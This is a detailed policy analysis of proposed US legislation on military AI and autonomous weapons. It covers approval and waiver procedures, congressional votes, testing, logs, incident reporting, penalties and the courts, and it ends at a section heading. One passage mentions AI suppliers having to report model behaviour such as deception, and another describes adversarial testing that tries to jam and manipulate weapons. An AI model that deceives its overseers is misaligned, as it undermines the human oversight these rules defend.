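Gillibrand's bill has one procedure for "high-consequence" uses of AI and a stricter one for autonomous weapons. The defense secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to set up a process for designating categories of AI as high-consequence. The secretary would have to include every category on the bill's own list and could add others. That list includes target recommendation for lethal operations, so if the Air Force bought a new program that recommends buildings to bomb, the program would need approval.

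The secretary chooses the approving official, who cannot rank below an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. This official must determine in writing that the Pentagon has done the following:

- tested the program under realistic conditions, including against an adversary "where feasible";
- completed a legal and policy review;
- documented the program's missions, limitations and likely failures;
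- given trained operators procedures for overriding it, and a fallback if it breaks down;
- arranged for logs, training and monitoring after deployment.

The list is demanding, but each item applies only "as appropriate to the application", and in practice the approving official would decide what is appropriate.

The secretary must then notify the armed services committees of both chambers at least 15 days before deployment. The notice has to describe the program, summarise its tests and identify the people accountable for using it. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security", the secretary may instead send the notice up to 48 hours after deployment, with a statement of those circumstances. This exception changes only the timing of the notice, so an official must still approve the program before deployment.

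The committees cannot refuse permission in either case. In 15 days they can question officials or threaten the program's budget, but Congress rarely passes a law that fast.

The notice rule may also cover less than its sponsor intends. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes it as a requirement for high-consequence systems generally, but the bill requires notice before the first deployment of a "category" of application. After notifying Congress of one targeting program, the Pentagon could argue that the next one belonged to the same category and needed no new notice.

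A larger gap is that the bill regulates approval for deployment but has no rule for software the military deployed years ago, such as the Maven Smart System. The Coons-Reed bill handles this better. It would generally require weapons that the Pentagon had exempted from review under Directive 3000.09 to go through its new review, and every verification would expire after three years.

### A vote of both chambers

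Gillibrand's bill bans autonomous weapons apart from a list of mostly defensive exceptions, so an official's approval is not enough. At least 30 days before an exempt weapon is fielded, the secretary must certify to the congressional defense committees that it fits an exception and has met conditions on testing, legal review and human control.

This 30-day wait has no emergency exception, so even in a war the Navy would have to wait a month to field a new anti-missile gun. The Air Force, meanwhile, could start using new targeting software and tell Congress two days later. This is backwards, since the gun protects a crew and the software helps choose what to bomb. The certification rule is also flawed because, read literally, it stops the Pentagon from developing a listed weapon until the secretary has certified that the weapon passed its tests.

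Section 8 lets the secretary ask Congress for permission for any autonomous weapon not on the list. A classified annex to the request must explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job, and set out the limits on the proposed weapon's use, the safeguards against unintended escalation and the judgment that people will exercise. The Pentagon's general counsel must certify that the weapon's intended use complies with the law of war, including the duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

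The Pentagon may field the weapon only if Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval, which both chambers pass and the president signs. A member must introduce the resolution within 30 days of the request. If a committee has not acted on it after another 20 days, the resolution moves to that chamber's calendar. In the Senate, debate lasts at most ten hours, nobody can offer amendments, and a simple majority decides. Opponents therefore cannot use the filibuster, which normally lets 41 senators block a bill. No similar provision guarantees a vote in the House, so its leaders could leave a resolution on the calendar indefinitely.

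An approval lasts three years. To renew it, the secretary must submit a new request and certify that the weapon has stayed within its approved limits.

Section 8 needs some repair to work as intended. The resolution must name the weapon and its missions, but the bill's prescribed wording mentions neither and has a blank only for the date of the request. The ban also covers development, while the prescribed resolution approves only "operational deployment". Senator Gillibrand's office describes the procedure as a way to "field" weapons, so she may not want a vote on every prototype. But the bill gives the Pentagon no clear way to get permission to build one. Congress could solve this by allowing development and testing without a vote and requiring a vote before fielding, when members would have test results.

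### Slotkin's waiver

Slotkin's bill lets the defense secretary, acting "without delegation", waive its limits on autonomous weapons for a particular system for up to a year. The waiver can cover both the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment and the duty to follow the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The secretary can renew it for up to a year, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

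The secretary must certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver. The secretary must also certify that the weapon is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained human operators doing the same work under the same conditions. Congress receives this certification within five days after the secretary issues the waiver, when the weapon could already be in combat. It also receives the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon, test results, and the time and area of intended use.

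The comparison with human operators is, on paper, the strictest condition in the bill. If trained operators choose the wrong target 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 trials in a row without an error to be 95% confident that a weapon does no worse. But the bill doesn't say how confident they must be, so a secretary in a hurry might accept 20 trials without an error as proof. A weapon that errs 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing that test.

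An error rate also counts failing to find a tank and hitting an ambulance equally, since both are contrary to the commander's intent. And the Pentagon may have no "documented error rate" for people doing the same job. If it has none, the secretary could not honestly sign the certification, but the bill gives nobody the power to reject a certification based on a guess.

Slotkin's procedure is better than Gillibrand's in one respect, because it requires an unclassified notice, with a classified annex if the secretary thinks it necessary. The public would normally learn that a waiver exists and why. Gillibrand puts the whole justification in a classified annex, so most voters and many outside experts could not judge the case before Congress votes on it.

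### What happens if Congress does nothing

If the Pentagon wanted to field an autonomous weapon that 60% of each chamber of Congress opposed, and every member voted, 261 of the 435 representatives and 60 of the 100 senators would vote against it.

Under an approval rule, the weapon stays illegal because the Pentagon needs a majority in both chambers and doesn't have one in either. Even with both majorities, the weapon would stay illegal if House leaders never scheduled a vote on the resolution.

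Under a disapproval rule, the Pentagon may field a weapon unless Congress passes a resolution to stop it. If 60% of each chamber opposes the weapon, Congress can pass the resolution, but the president can veto it. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance, so the president needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto. The opponents would be 29 votes short in the House and seven short in the Senate, and the Pentagon could field the weapon.

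Congress used to have an easier way to block executive actions. From the 1930s, it passed many laws that gave the executive some power but let one or both chambers cancel a particular use of it without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended this "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House then voted to cancel the suspension, as immigration law allowed either chamber to do.

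The Court held that the House had in effect made law, because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights. The Constitution allows Congress to make law only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White pointed out in his dissent that the ruling undermined clauses in nearly 200 statutes.

The law on arms exports once let the two chambers of Congress block a large sale without the president's agreement. Congress rewrote it in early 1986 to require a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. That spring Congress voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, by 73 to 22 in the Senate and 356 to 62 in the House. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the most controversial missiles from the package. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the number needed, and the sale went through.

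Gillibrand's approval rule is constitutional under *Chadha*, even though its effect is much like a one-chamber veto. If her bill became law, the weapon would already be illegal, so a chamber that refused to pass an approval resolution would leave the law as it was.

An approval rule would require the Pentagon to ask Congress before fielding a weapon, and members would have to vote for it publicly. The rule does not guarantee restraint. The Republicans who controlled both chambers when Gillibrand introduced her bill could have approved any weapon on party-line votes, without facing a filibuster.

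### A committee veto in the Coons-Reed bill

One clause of the Coons-Reed bill may be unconstitutional under *Chadha*. It would exempt a weapon from the bill's policy, duties and reviews even though no human operator continuously monitors it. The secretary would first have to put the weapon through the bill's review, find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and then notify the congressional defense committees. The exemption would take effect if none of the committees objected within 30 days.

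That gives a single committee a veto over the executive, although the Supreme Court held in 1983 that even a full chamber cannot have one. Congress has kept writing committee vetoes into laws since then, and agencies often respect them because the same committees influence their budgets. But presidents have repeatedly declared such clauses unenforceable, so a secretary determined to have the weapon could treat a committee's objection as nonbinding.

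If the dispute reached court, the judges would have to decide how much of the exemption survived without the veto. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down the House's veto but kept the executive's power to suspend deportations. The same result here would let the secretary exempt weapons after a 30-day wait, even if the committee objected. A court might instead strike down the whole exemption if it concluded that Congress would never have granted the power without the veto. Coons and Reed could avoid the problem by requiring a joint resolution of approval instead of letting the committee object.

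The bill's separate ban on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to an exempt weapon. But the weapon would no longer need a new verification every three years, which is odd because nobody is monitoring it continuously.

| Route | Who gives permission | When Congress learns of it | If Congress does nothing | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand: high-consequence AI | An under secretary, the vice chairman or someone more senior | 15 days before deployment, or up to 48 hours after it | Use goes ahead | No expiry date |
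| Gillibrand: autonomous weapons on the list of exceptions | Defense secretary, by certification | 30 days before fielding | Use goes ahead | No expiry date |
| Gillibrand: other autonomous weapons | Congress, by joint resolution | When the secretary asks | Weapon stays illegal | Three years, renewable by another vote |
| Slotkin: waiver for an autonomous weapon | Defense secretary in person | Up to five days after the waiver | Use goes ahead | One year, renewable by the secretary |
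| Coons-Reed: weapon without continuous monitoring | Defense secretary, unless a committee objects | 30 days before the exemption | Use goes ahead | No expiry date |

### Can an interested official be the judge?

Roberto González, the anthropologist who called Slotkin's standard a loophole, asked Responsible Statecraft what the point of Gillibrand's bill was if "an Undersecretary of Defense like Emil Michael" could approve AI for lethal targeting or nuclear command. The outlet described Michael, a former Uber executive, as a staunch advocate of military AI with close ties to defense contractors. González called it "misleading" to suggest the legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI.

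He is right about targeting software, for which the bill only requires approval, but wrong about autonomous weapons outside the exceptions, which no under secretary could approve. He is also wrong about the launch and targeting of nuclear weapons, which, on the better reading of the bill, nobody in the Pentagon could approve.

His objection applies more strongly to the Coons-Reed bill. Gillibrand's bill lets the secretary choose among several senior officials, but the Coons-Reed bill names the under secretary for research and engineering, whose post Michael held. That official alone would verify a weapon before prototyping or formal development. Before fielding, the official would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs but would not need the vice chairman's agreement.

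The same under secretary could waive the updated legal review that a weapon needs before fielding, if the Pentagon was deploying it "in response to real-world conflict or for compelling national interest". The bill allows this "temporarily", but "for longer than one year". The drafters probably meant "no longer than one year". As printed, the clause sets no maximum length for the waiver and does not require anyone to tell Congress.

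Like the directive, Schiff's bill requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman to agree at each stage. All three work for the same secretary, so they are not independent of the Pentagon. But the under secretary for policy does not run the office that develops the technology, and has less reason to want a particular program to succeed. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law. If the committee used the reviewers in Coons and Reed's proposal, the statute would require fewer officials to agree than the policy it replaces.

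### Are the exceptions strict?

Klare considers the exceptions in the Gillibrand and Slotkin bills "very strict". He told Responsible Statecraft that they apply in extraordinary circumstances and would require "a credible explanation" from senior Pentagon officials. Slotkin's error-rate test supports his view, because a secretary who took it seriously could waive the limits only for a weapon with a strong test record. But neither bill requires the secretary's explanation to be credible, so a waiver or late notice would still be valid if the explanation was poor.

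Liang welcomed Gillibrand's approach, arguing that nuclear matters are so consequential that Congress should "place the burden on the Pentagon to explain and justify" new AI tools. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have to persuade a majority in each chamber to pass a joint resolution. Nuclear software that the bill does not ban would go through the weaker procedure, in which the Pentagon explains the tool to Congress without needing its approval, and only if the secretary designated the software as high-consequence.

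John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, noted that national security bills often include waivers. For weapons that could kill civilians with little or no human intervention, he would rather make Congress "affirmatively vote" than rely on waivers limited only by the executive's own findings and by reporting rules.

Arms exports provide some evidence on this disagreement about how officials behave under pressure. Federal law normally gives Congress 30 days to review a large sale to a Gulf state, but the president can skip the wait by declaring that an emergency requires the sale. In May 2019, members of Congress were holding up some sales because of civilian deaths in Yemen when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency over threats from Iran. The declaration cleared 22 arms transfers worth about $8 billion, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United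 Arab Emirates.

Both chambers passed resolutions against some of the sales, and President Trump vetoed them. The Senate vote to override one of the vetoes was 45 to 40, 12 votes short of the required two-thirds. In 2020 the State Department's inspector general found that Pompeo had complied with the emergency clause. The statute does not define an emergency, and the inspector general did not judge whether there had been one, but did find that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians. The Biden administration also used the clause, invoking it twice in December 2023 to send ammunition to Israel.

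Slotkin leaves "extraordinary circumstances" undefined, just as the arms export law does not define an emergency. Her error-rate test would make a waiver harder to justify, but the 2019 sales suggest that Congress could not stop a secretary who was determined to grant one and had the president's support.

The transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine shows that even a precise legal limit may not stop an export. These shells scatter bomblets, some of which do not explode at first and can kill civilians years later. Congress had banned exports of cluster munitions in which more than 1% of the bomblets fail to explode. In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine shells that the Pentagon said had a failure rate of up to 2.35%.

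Biden used a waiver in the Foreign Assistance Act, so he did not need an exception in the export limit itself. The waiver lets a president provide aid despite such limits after finding that the aid is vital to national security. Six days after the announcement, the House voted 276 to 147 against an amendment to block the transfer. Ukraine was running short of artillery ammunition, and most members evidently thought the decision defensible. If the law had required approval from Congress, Biden might well have won the vote.

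The Gulf arms sales support Chappell, because majorities in both chambers opposed the executive's action but could not prevent it. The Ukraine case is less clear, because a waiver let the president act quickly on something that the House, at least, was unwilling to stop. Congress can also act quickly when it agrees. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it authorised force against those responsible.

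Klare conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". Gillibrand's approval rule would make that harder, but the secretary could still avoid the vote by certifying that a weapon was defensive or semi-autonomous. The Pentagon could also look for a waiver in another law, as Biden did. One statute on urgent wartime purchases, for example, lets the defense secretary waive legal testing requirements for equipment that troops need to prevent casualties. Congress could prevent this by stating that no general waiver applies to the AI limits unless it names them.

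William Hartung, who studies the arms industry at the Quincy Institute, told Responsible Statecraft that the bills were "flawed" and had loopholes, but he credited the senators with proposing something that Congress could debate and perhaps improve. The most useful improvement to Slotkin's bill would be to require a vote of Congress to keep a weapon legal after its waiver runs out. Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed a similar rule for national emergencies in 2021, in a bill under which a president's declaration would have lapsed after 30 days without a vote of Congress. With the same limit on waivers, the secretary could issue one within hours of an attack, but the weapon would become illegal again a month later unless majorities in both chambers had voted to keep it.

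## Enforcement by testing, records, funding limits and penalties

Banning a weapon achieves little if the Pentagon can keep using it without outsiders noticing. The bills from Gillibrand, Schiff and Kelly include many requirements that would help reveal violations, such as tests, logs and incident reports, but far fewer provisions for what happens after a violation is found.

### Tests, and the office that would oversee them

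Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The services run the trials, but the director approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress.

Kelly's bill would bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that works without human supervision until the director certified that it was reliable and allowed for "ultimate human responsibility". Before certification, an independent team would try to jam the weapon, feed it false signals and manipulate it in other ways. The director would also have to publish test standards within 18 months, so outside engineers could judge how demanding they were. The certification requirement would not cover a weapon that has a supervisor, however little the supervisor can do.

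Schiff's bill requires tests for a wider range of weapons, including semi-autonomous ones that use AI to propose targets. The tests must include "realistic civilian presence", because a weapon that performs well on an empty test site may never have been tested around civilian people or vehicles. Read literally, this requirement applies even to the defensive systems that the bill exempts from its design rules.

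Both senators want new tests after important changes to a weapon's software. If each round of testing took the roughly 300 trials needed to check for a 1% error rate, a weapon updated every month would need 3,600 trials a year. Firing that many munitions to check software would be impractical, so testers would rely heavily on simulation, which Schiff's bill encourages. A simulation includes only the situations its designers thought of. Kelly requires retesting only after a "significant" update and does not specify who decides which updates are significant, although that person would largely control how much testing took place.

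The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would make the test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against adversaries who adapt. But Liang reported that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and to stop using contractors.

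An office that small would be poorly suited to hold Kelly's veto. If it tested weapons properly, a backlog would form, and the services would press the director to sign off without much evidence. The director would probably give in, because the post is a political appointment and the president can dismiss whoever holds it.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final authorization act on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Those reports are one of the few places where the public can learn that a weapon has failed its tests. But extra deputies cannot replace test engineers, and a separate appropriations act funds the office.

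Another proposal could weaken independent testing. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the Senate committee wants a new command for robotic and autonomous systems whose commander would be their main operational test authority. The officer responsible for getting drones to the troops would then also run the trials used to decide whether the drones are ready, which would make a well-staffed test office more necessary.

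### Records and incident reports

Schiff and Kelly would require records of the target data, the software's "decision logic" and the operator's actions, in enough detail to review an attack afterwards. Gillibrand's bill would require logs that can support an investigation.

In the earlier example of the list of 200 buildings, timestamps in such records would show that the officer spent five seconds on each building, and the log would show how many the officer rejected. If the officer rejected none, an investigator would have good reason to doubt that anyone had exercised judgment.

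Records are less useful for a loitering munition that finds a tank on its own, because the explosion destroys its memory. Enemy jamming may also have stopped it from sending data back. The surviving records are at the launch site: the area, time limit and target type that the officer entered, the software version, and the video up to the moment the link failed. None of the three bills requires the launch unit to keep these records.

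"Decision logic" is also hard to record for a modern AI system. A neural network produces its output through millions or billions of calculations, and a record of them would explain very little. Investigators could learn more by running the same inputs through the same version of the software, then changing one thing at a time, such as removing an outdated map. This requires the original inputs and the exact software version, so the law should explicitly require the Pentagon to keep both.

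Someone also has to review the records, which Kelly's proposal would allow but not require. Schiff's would require reports to Congress on "significant" uses of AI in operations, including any that killed civilians. Neither would require reviewing a random sample of ordinary attacks, which would be the best way to find out whether operators were routinely approving whatever the machine proposed.

The Senate committee's draft would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much as Kelly's bill proposes. Kelly's list of reportable events includes any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. For example, an operator who called off a system's attack on an ambulance would have to report it. Near misses are useful evidence because they are likely to be more common than disasters and the people involved survive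 to explain what happened.

The final act's "test and evaluation repository" appears to be a list of laboratories, ranges and other places where the Pentagon can test weapons. The House Armed Services Committee described its own proposal for a central repository that way.

Kelly recommends that the Pentagon model its incident reporting on aviation. In the US system, pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly. Pilots report because NASA cannot take away their licences. The repository Kelly proposes would belong to the Pentagon, which also decides promotions and discipline, so operators would have more reason not to report their mistakes.

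Gillibrand's bill would require companies that supply the most capable AI models to report the theft of a model or tampering with its training data within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or behaviour such as deception within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. This would be useful for security, but a targeting program that recommended a school as a target because of an old database would not clearly count as an incident. The bill's list of incidents mentions risks to the Pentagon's operations, personnel and systems, but not to civilians.

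Gillibrand and Schiff would also require continuous monitoring after a system enters service. Schiff best explains the purpose, which is to detect when a change in the design or surroundings means the old tests no longer apply. The duty applies only "to the greatest extent possible", and neither bill sets an error rate or other measure that would trigger a new test.

### What follows a breach

Schiff's bill goes furthest in specifying what must happen when a weapon breaks the rules. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the defense secretary would have to review every covered system already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that the secretary could not declare compliant. But the secretary would also have to send Congress a plan that includes a justification, "if any, for continued use of the system pending remediation", which would be unnecessary if all use had stopped. An earlier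 section calls for similar reports twice a year on non-compliant systems that remain in the field. A secretary who wanted to keep a weapon would cite these passages as evidence that Congress expected some non-compliant weapons to stay in service.

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, which also relies on reports and justifications, has a poor record. It requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a major weapons programme exceeds its budget, and to cancel, restructure or recertify the programme. The watchdog group POGO (2026) calls the act poorly enforced and wants programmes to need reauthorisation by Congress after a second critical overrun. In 2024 the estimated cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile rose by 81%, and the Pentagon certified that the programme should continue.

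**Inspectors general** can investigate inside the Pentagon and have access to secret files. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry that touches operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must then be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials. The duty to notify Congress, a safeguard on which the AI bills also rely heavily, did little to protect the inspectors general.

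Congressional committees can call witnesses, demand documents and hold up money. In the Senate committee's draft of the authorization act, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), one section limits the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. Two other sections limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, who would approve autonomous weapons under the Coons-Reed bill. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' drafts as an effort to check the Pentagon's policy power. The bills from Gillibrand, Schiff and Kelly, however, do not withhold any money.

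**A ban on spending** would be stronger than a bare prohibition because existing law already penalizes officials who violate it. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend money for a purpose that Congress has not funded or has prohibited. Agencies must report violations to Congress. An official who breaks the act can lose pay or be fired, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Markey and Lieu's 2023 nuclear bill used this method to deny federal money for autonomous launch.

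The Antideficiency Act's criminal penalty is mostly theoretical, since no official is known to have been convicted under it. In May 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, without giving the 30 days' notice that Congress required before money could be spent on such transfers. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had violated both the spending condition and the act by spending nearly $1 million on the transfer. The administration replied that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life and interfered with the president's constitutional duties, and nobody was prosecuted.

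### González's question about penalties

The bills from Gillibrand, Schiff and Kelly contain no penalties. Roberto González asked Responsible Statecraft what would happen to military personnel who broke the new laws. If the answer was a reprimand or "a slap on the wrist", he said, "then what's the point?" Congress has written penalties into weapons law before, including a 1989 law under which anyone who knowingly develops or produces a biological weapon can go to prison for life.

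Military law would fill part of the gap. A service member who disobeys a lawful general order can receive a dishonourable discharge and two years' confinement. But the AI bills place most of their duties on "the Secretary" or "the Department", so the Pentagon would first have to turn those duties into orders for the troops. Even then, an operator who used a forbidden weapon on a superior's orders would usually have a defence, unless the operator knew the order was illegal or anyone of ordinary sense would have known. A drone operator, for example, can't be expected to know that an official in Washington approved the drone based on an incomplete test report.

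A past case supports González's expectation that punishment will be light. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators concluded that the crew had not known the building was a hospital.

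Harsher penalties for operators would often punish the wrong person and discourage the honest reports that Kelly's repository depends on. The aviation system protects people who admit an honest mistake, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Congress could create similar protection, with penalties for destroying records, concealing incidents or knowingly using a banned weapon.

The senior officials who sign certifications are a better target for penalties. Federal law already makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly make a false statement in a document that the law requires the executive to send to Congress. That would cover a secretary who certified tests they knew had never taken place, but not one who was merely careless. The Justice Department, which answers to the same president as the secretary, would decide whether to prosecute.

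### Why the courts would rarely decide

A person who wants to sue in a US federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. This requirement, called standing, excludes most of the people likely to object to an autonomous weapon, such as taxpayers and arms control groups, because they have suffered no injury of their own. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress generally cannot sue merely because a law has reduced their power as legislators, and lower courts have since dismissed suits by members who tried to challenge a war.

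Secrecy makes standing harder to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their own communications. Someone who feared attack by a secret weapon would have the same difficulty. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, which sometimes ends the case.

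The families of people killed in a strike have clearly suffered an injury, but other rules block their lawsuits. The main statute for suing the government over wrongful acts excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime or that arise abroad. Courts also treat many military decisions as political questions. The owners of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan sued after US missiles destroyed it in 1998, but a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2010 that judges could not second-guess the president's choice of target.

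A clear statutory ban would make judges more willing to hear a challenge to a weapon. They are reluctant to decide whether an attack was wise, but deciding whether Congress has banned a weapon is ordinary legal work. The case would still need a suitable party. A service member on trial for refusing to operate a banned weapon could argue that the order was illegal, and a company that lost a contract to the weapon's maker might challenge the award. Congress could also write a right to sue into the law, but plaintiffs would still have to show an injury, as the Constitution requires.

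### The commander-in-chief objection

A president who disliked the limits could argue that Congress had no power to impose them. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and lawyers for administrations of both parties have maintained that Congress may not dictate how a commander fights. In the classic statement of this view, Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in 1866 that Congress may pass the laws a war requires unless they interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Choosing which weapon to use against which target seems to be part of conducting a campaign.

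Defenders of the bills can point to several powers the Constitution gives Congress. Congress raises armies, provides a navy and makes rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces", and nobody may spend public money unless Congress appropriates it. The president commands the forces that Congress supplies, but has no constitutional right to a weapon that Congress has refused to fund.

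Courts have also enforced statutory limits on wartime orders. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorised the seizure of American ships sailing *to* French ports. President John Adams's navy secretary told captains to seize ships coming *from* French ports as well, and Captain George Little seized one. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held him personally liable for damages because the order went beyond the statute. In the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

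The strength of the objection depends on what a rule regulates. It is weakest when Congress refuses to pay for developing or buying a weapon, as Gillibrand's procurement ban would do without directly using Congress's power over spending. A general rule on how the forces may use a whole class of weapons is also fairly safe, since Congress has long regulated military conduct. The Beyer bill's demand for a second source on every target comes closest to managing a battle, and a president would probably challenge it first. The nuclear launch ban is easier to defend than it may seem, because it leaves the president free to decide whether to launch and only stops software from making that decision.

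Courts seldom hear these disputes, so a president who claimed an emergency power might never have to prove the claim. The dispute over the Bergdahl exchange ended without such proof, with the executive and Congress's auditors each insisting they were right.

### Three earlier limits on US weapons

Congress has limited U.S. weapons before, and three laws from the end of the Cold War and the years after it show what makes such limits effective.

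**Anti-satellite tests.** In the early 1980s the US Air Force developed a missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at a satellite. On 13 September 1985 one destroyed an ageing American research satellite. That December Congress banned spending on further tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon first. The Air Force complied, and in 1986 it aimed two test missiles at the infrared light of stars. Congress could be confident that neither country was cheating, because a hit leaves debris that both countries' radars can track.

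Congress renewed the ban each year until the Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988. Soviet restraint helped sustain the ban, and so did the programme's rising cost, which was harder to defend for a weapon the Air Force could not fully test. A later ban, on firing an Army laser at satellites, showed the weakness of yearly bans. It lapsed in 1995, after Republicans won control of Congress, and the Army fired the laser at a satellite two years later.

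**Nuclear tests.** In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a spending bill that stopped nuclear test explosions for nine months. The bill then allowed up to 15 tests, mainly for safety, before banning them completely from the end of September 1996. President Clinton chose not to conduct any of these tests, and the United States went more than three decades without a test explosion. Seismometers around the world would have detected a breach involving any but the smallest underground explosions.

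The statutory ban itself ended much sooner. It was to lapse if another country tested after September 1996, and India and Pakistan did so in May 1998. Since then the restraint has rested on policy. The United States had signed a test ban treaty, which the Senate refused to approve in 1999, and the weapons laboratories had received billions of dollars for computer simulations and other ways to check warheads without exploding them. The law had given the government time to develop these alternatives, and people with an interest in them kept the restraint going. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to resume, but his energy secretary then said the planned tests involved no nuclear explosions.

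**Low-yield warheads.** In 1993 Congress banned research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Supporters of the ban feared that a smaller weapon would be more tempting to use. Outsiders could not have detected a violation, because much of the research consists of calculations by scientists with security clearances.

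The ban nonetheless seems to have affected the scientists' work. The George W. Bush administration complained that it had a chilling effect on research, and after Congress repealed it in 2003, the head of the nuclear weapons agency told the laboratories that they could explore ideas without fear of accidentally breaking a vague rule. Laboratory lawyers and managers had evidently taken the ban seriously. This evidence is indirect, and the administration had a motive to exaggerate the effect because it wanted the ban repealed. After the repeal, engineers still needed specific approval from Congress to develop such a weapon, and Congress gave it for a submarine warhead in 2018.

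### How far software resembles them

Autonomy has most in common with low-yield warhead research. An update that lets a drone choose its own targets produces no debris or seismic signal and does not change the drone's appearance. It may be the work of a few programmers. Modifying a weapon can also greatly change its purpose. In 2008, the US Navy adapted a ship's missile defence system within weeks, largely by altering the software, and used it to shoot down a failing US spy satellite.

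A spending ban is also harder to apply to code. The Air Force needed money for each anti-satellite test, and an auditor could find that spending in the accounts. But a drone that recognises a tank uses much the same software whether it attacks the tank itself or shows it to an operator. If Congress banned spending on the drone that attacks but funded the one that shows the tank to an operator, the Pentagon could lawfully pay for nearly all the work that the banned version required.

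Demand for the weapons also differs, because none of the three earlier laws took away something US forces were using in a war. Autonomous drones and targeting software are already valuable in combat, so commanders would press much harder for exceptions. The 1993 ban relied on insiders to obey a rule that outsiders could not check, and such obedience is less certain when following the rule may get soldiers killed.

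One advantage of software for an inspector is that a computer can reduce any program to a short string of characters, called a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single line. The test office could record the hash of the version it had tested, and each weapon could be designed to run only that version. An inspector who plugged into a drone at a base could check in seconds whether its code matched. Congress could then forbid spending on the operational use of any weapon whose software did not match an approved hash, which would give auditors something definite to check.

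A matching hash proves only that the code is the version that was tested, not that it is safe. The hash would also have to cover settings and data files, since changing one setting may be enough to turn on an autonomous mode. In a war, engineers may need to fix a fault overnight, so the law would need a fast route for urgent repairs and a deadline for testing them afterwards. Targeting programs that take in new intelligence every minute are even harder to check this way, because their recommendations can change while the code stays the same.

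The best witnesses for those programs would be the people who build and operate them. Kelly's bill would let operators report worries about reliability without fear of reprisal. Schiff's bill protects a larger group, including developers, and lets them report breaches of the law itself in confidence. But it adds that confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". The drafters probably meant to stop wrongdoers from using the procedure to protect themselves, but the clause as written could also expose an engineer who reported that the Pentagon was using a banned weapon. Congress should rewrite it to protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith.

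## What became of the proposals in the 2027 defense authorization act

Within two days of the Coons-Reed bill's introduction, the Senate Armed Services Committee had put most of it into its draft of the annual defense authorization act. Six months later, on 8 December 2026, the House Armed Services Committee released a final text of the act, but neither chamber had voted on it by that evening. It is unconfirmed whether this text keeps the Senate committee's rules on AI.

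### Two committees in one week

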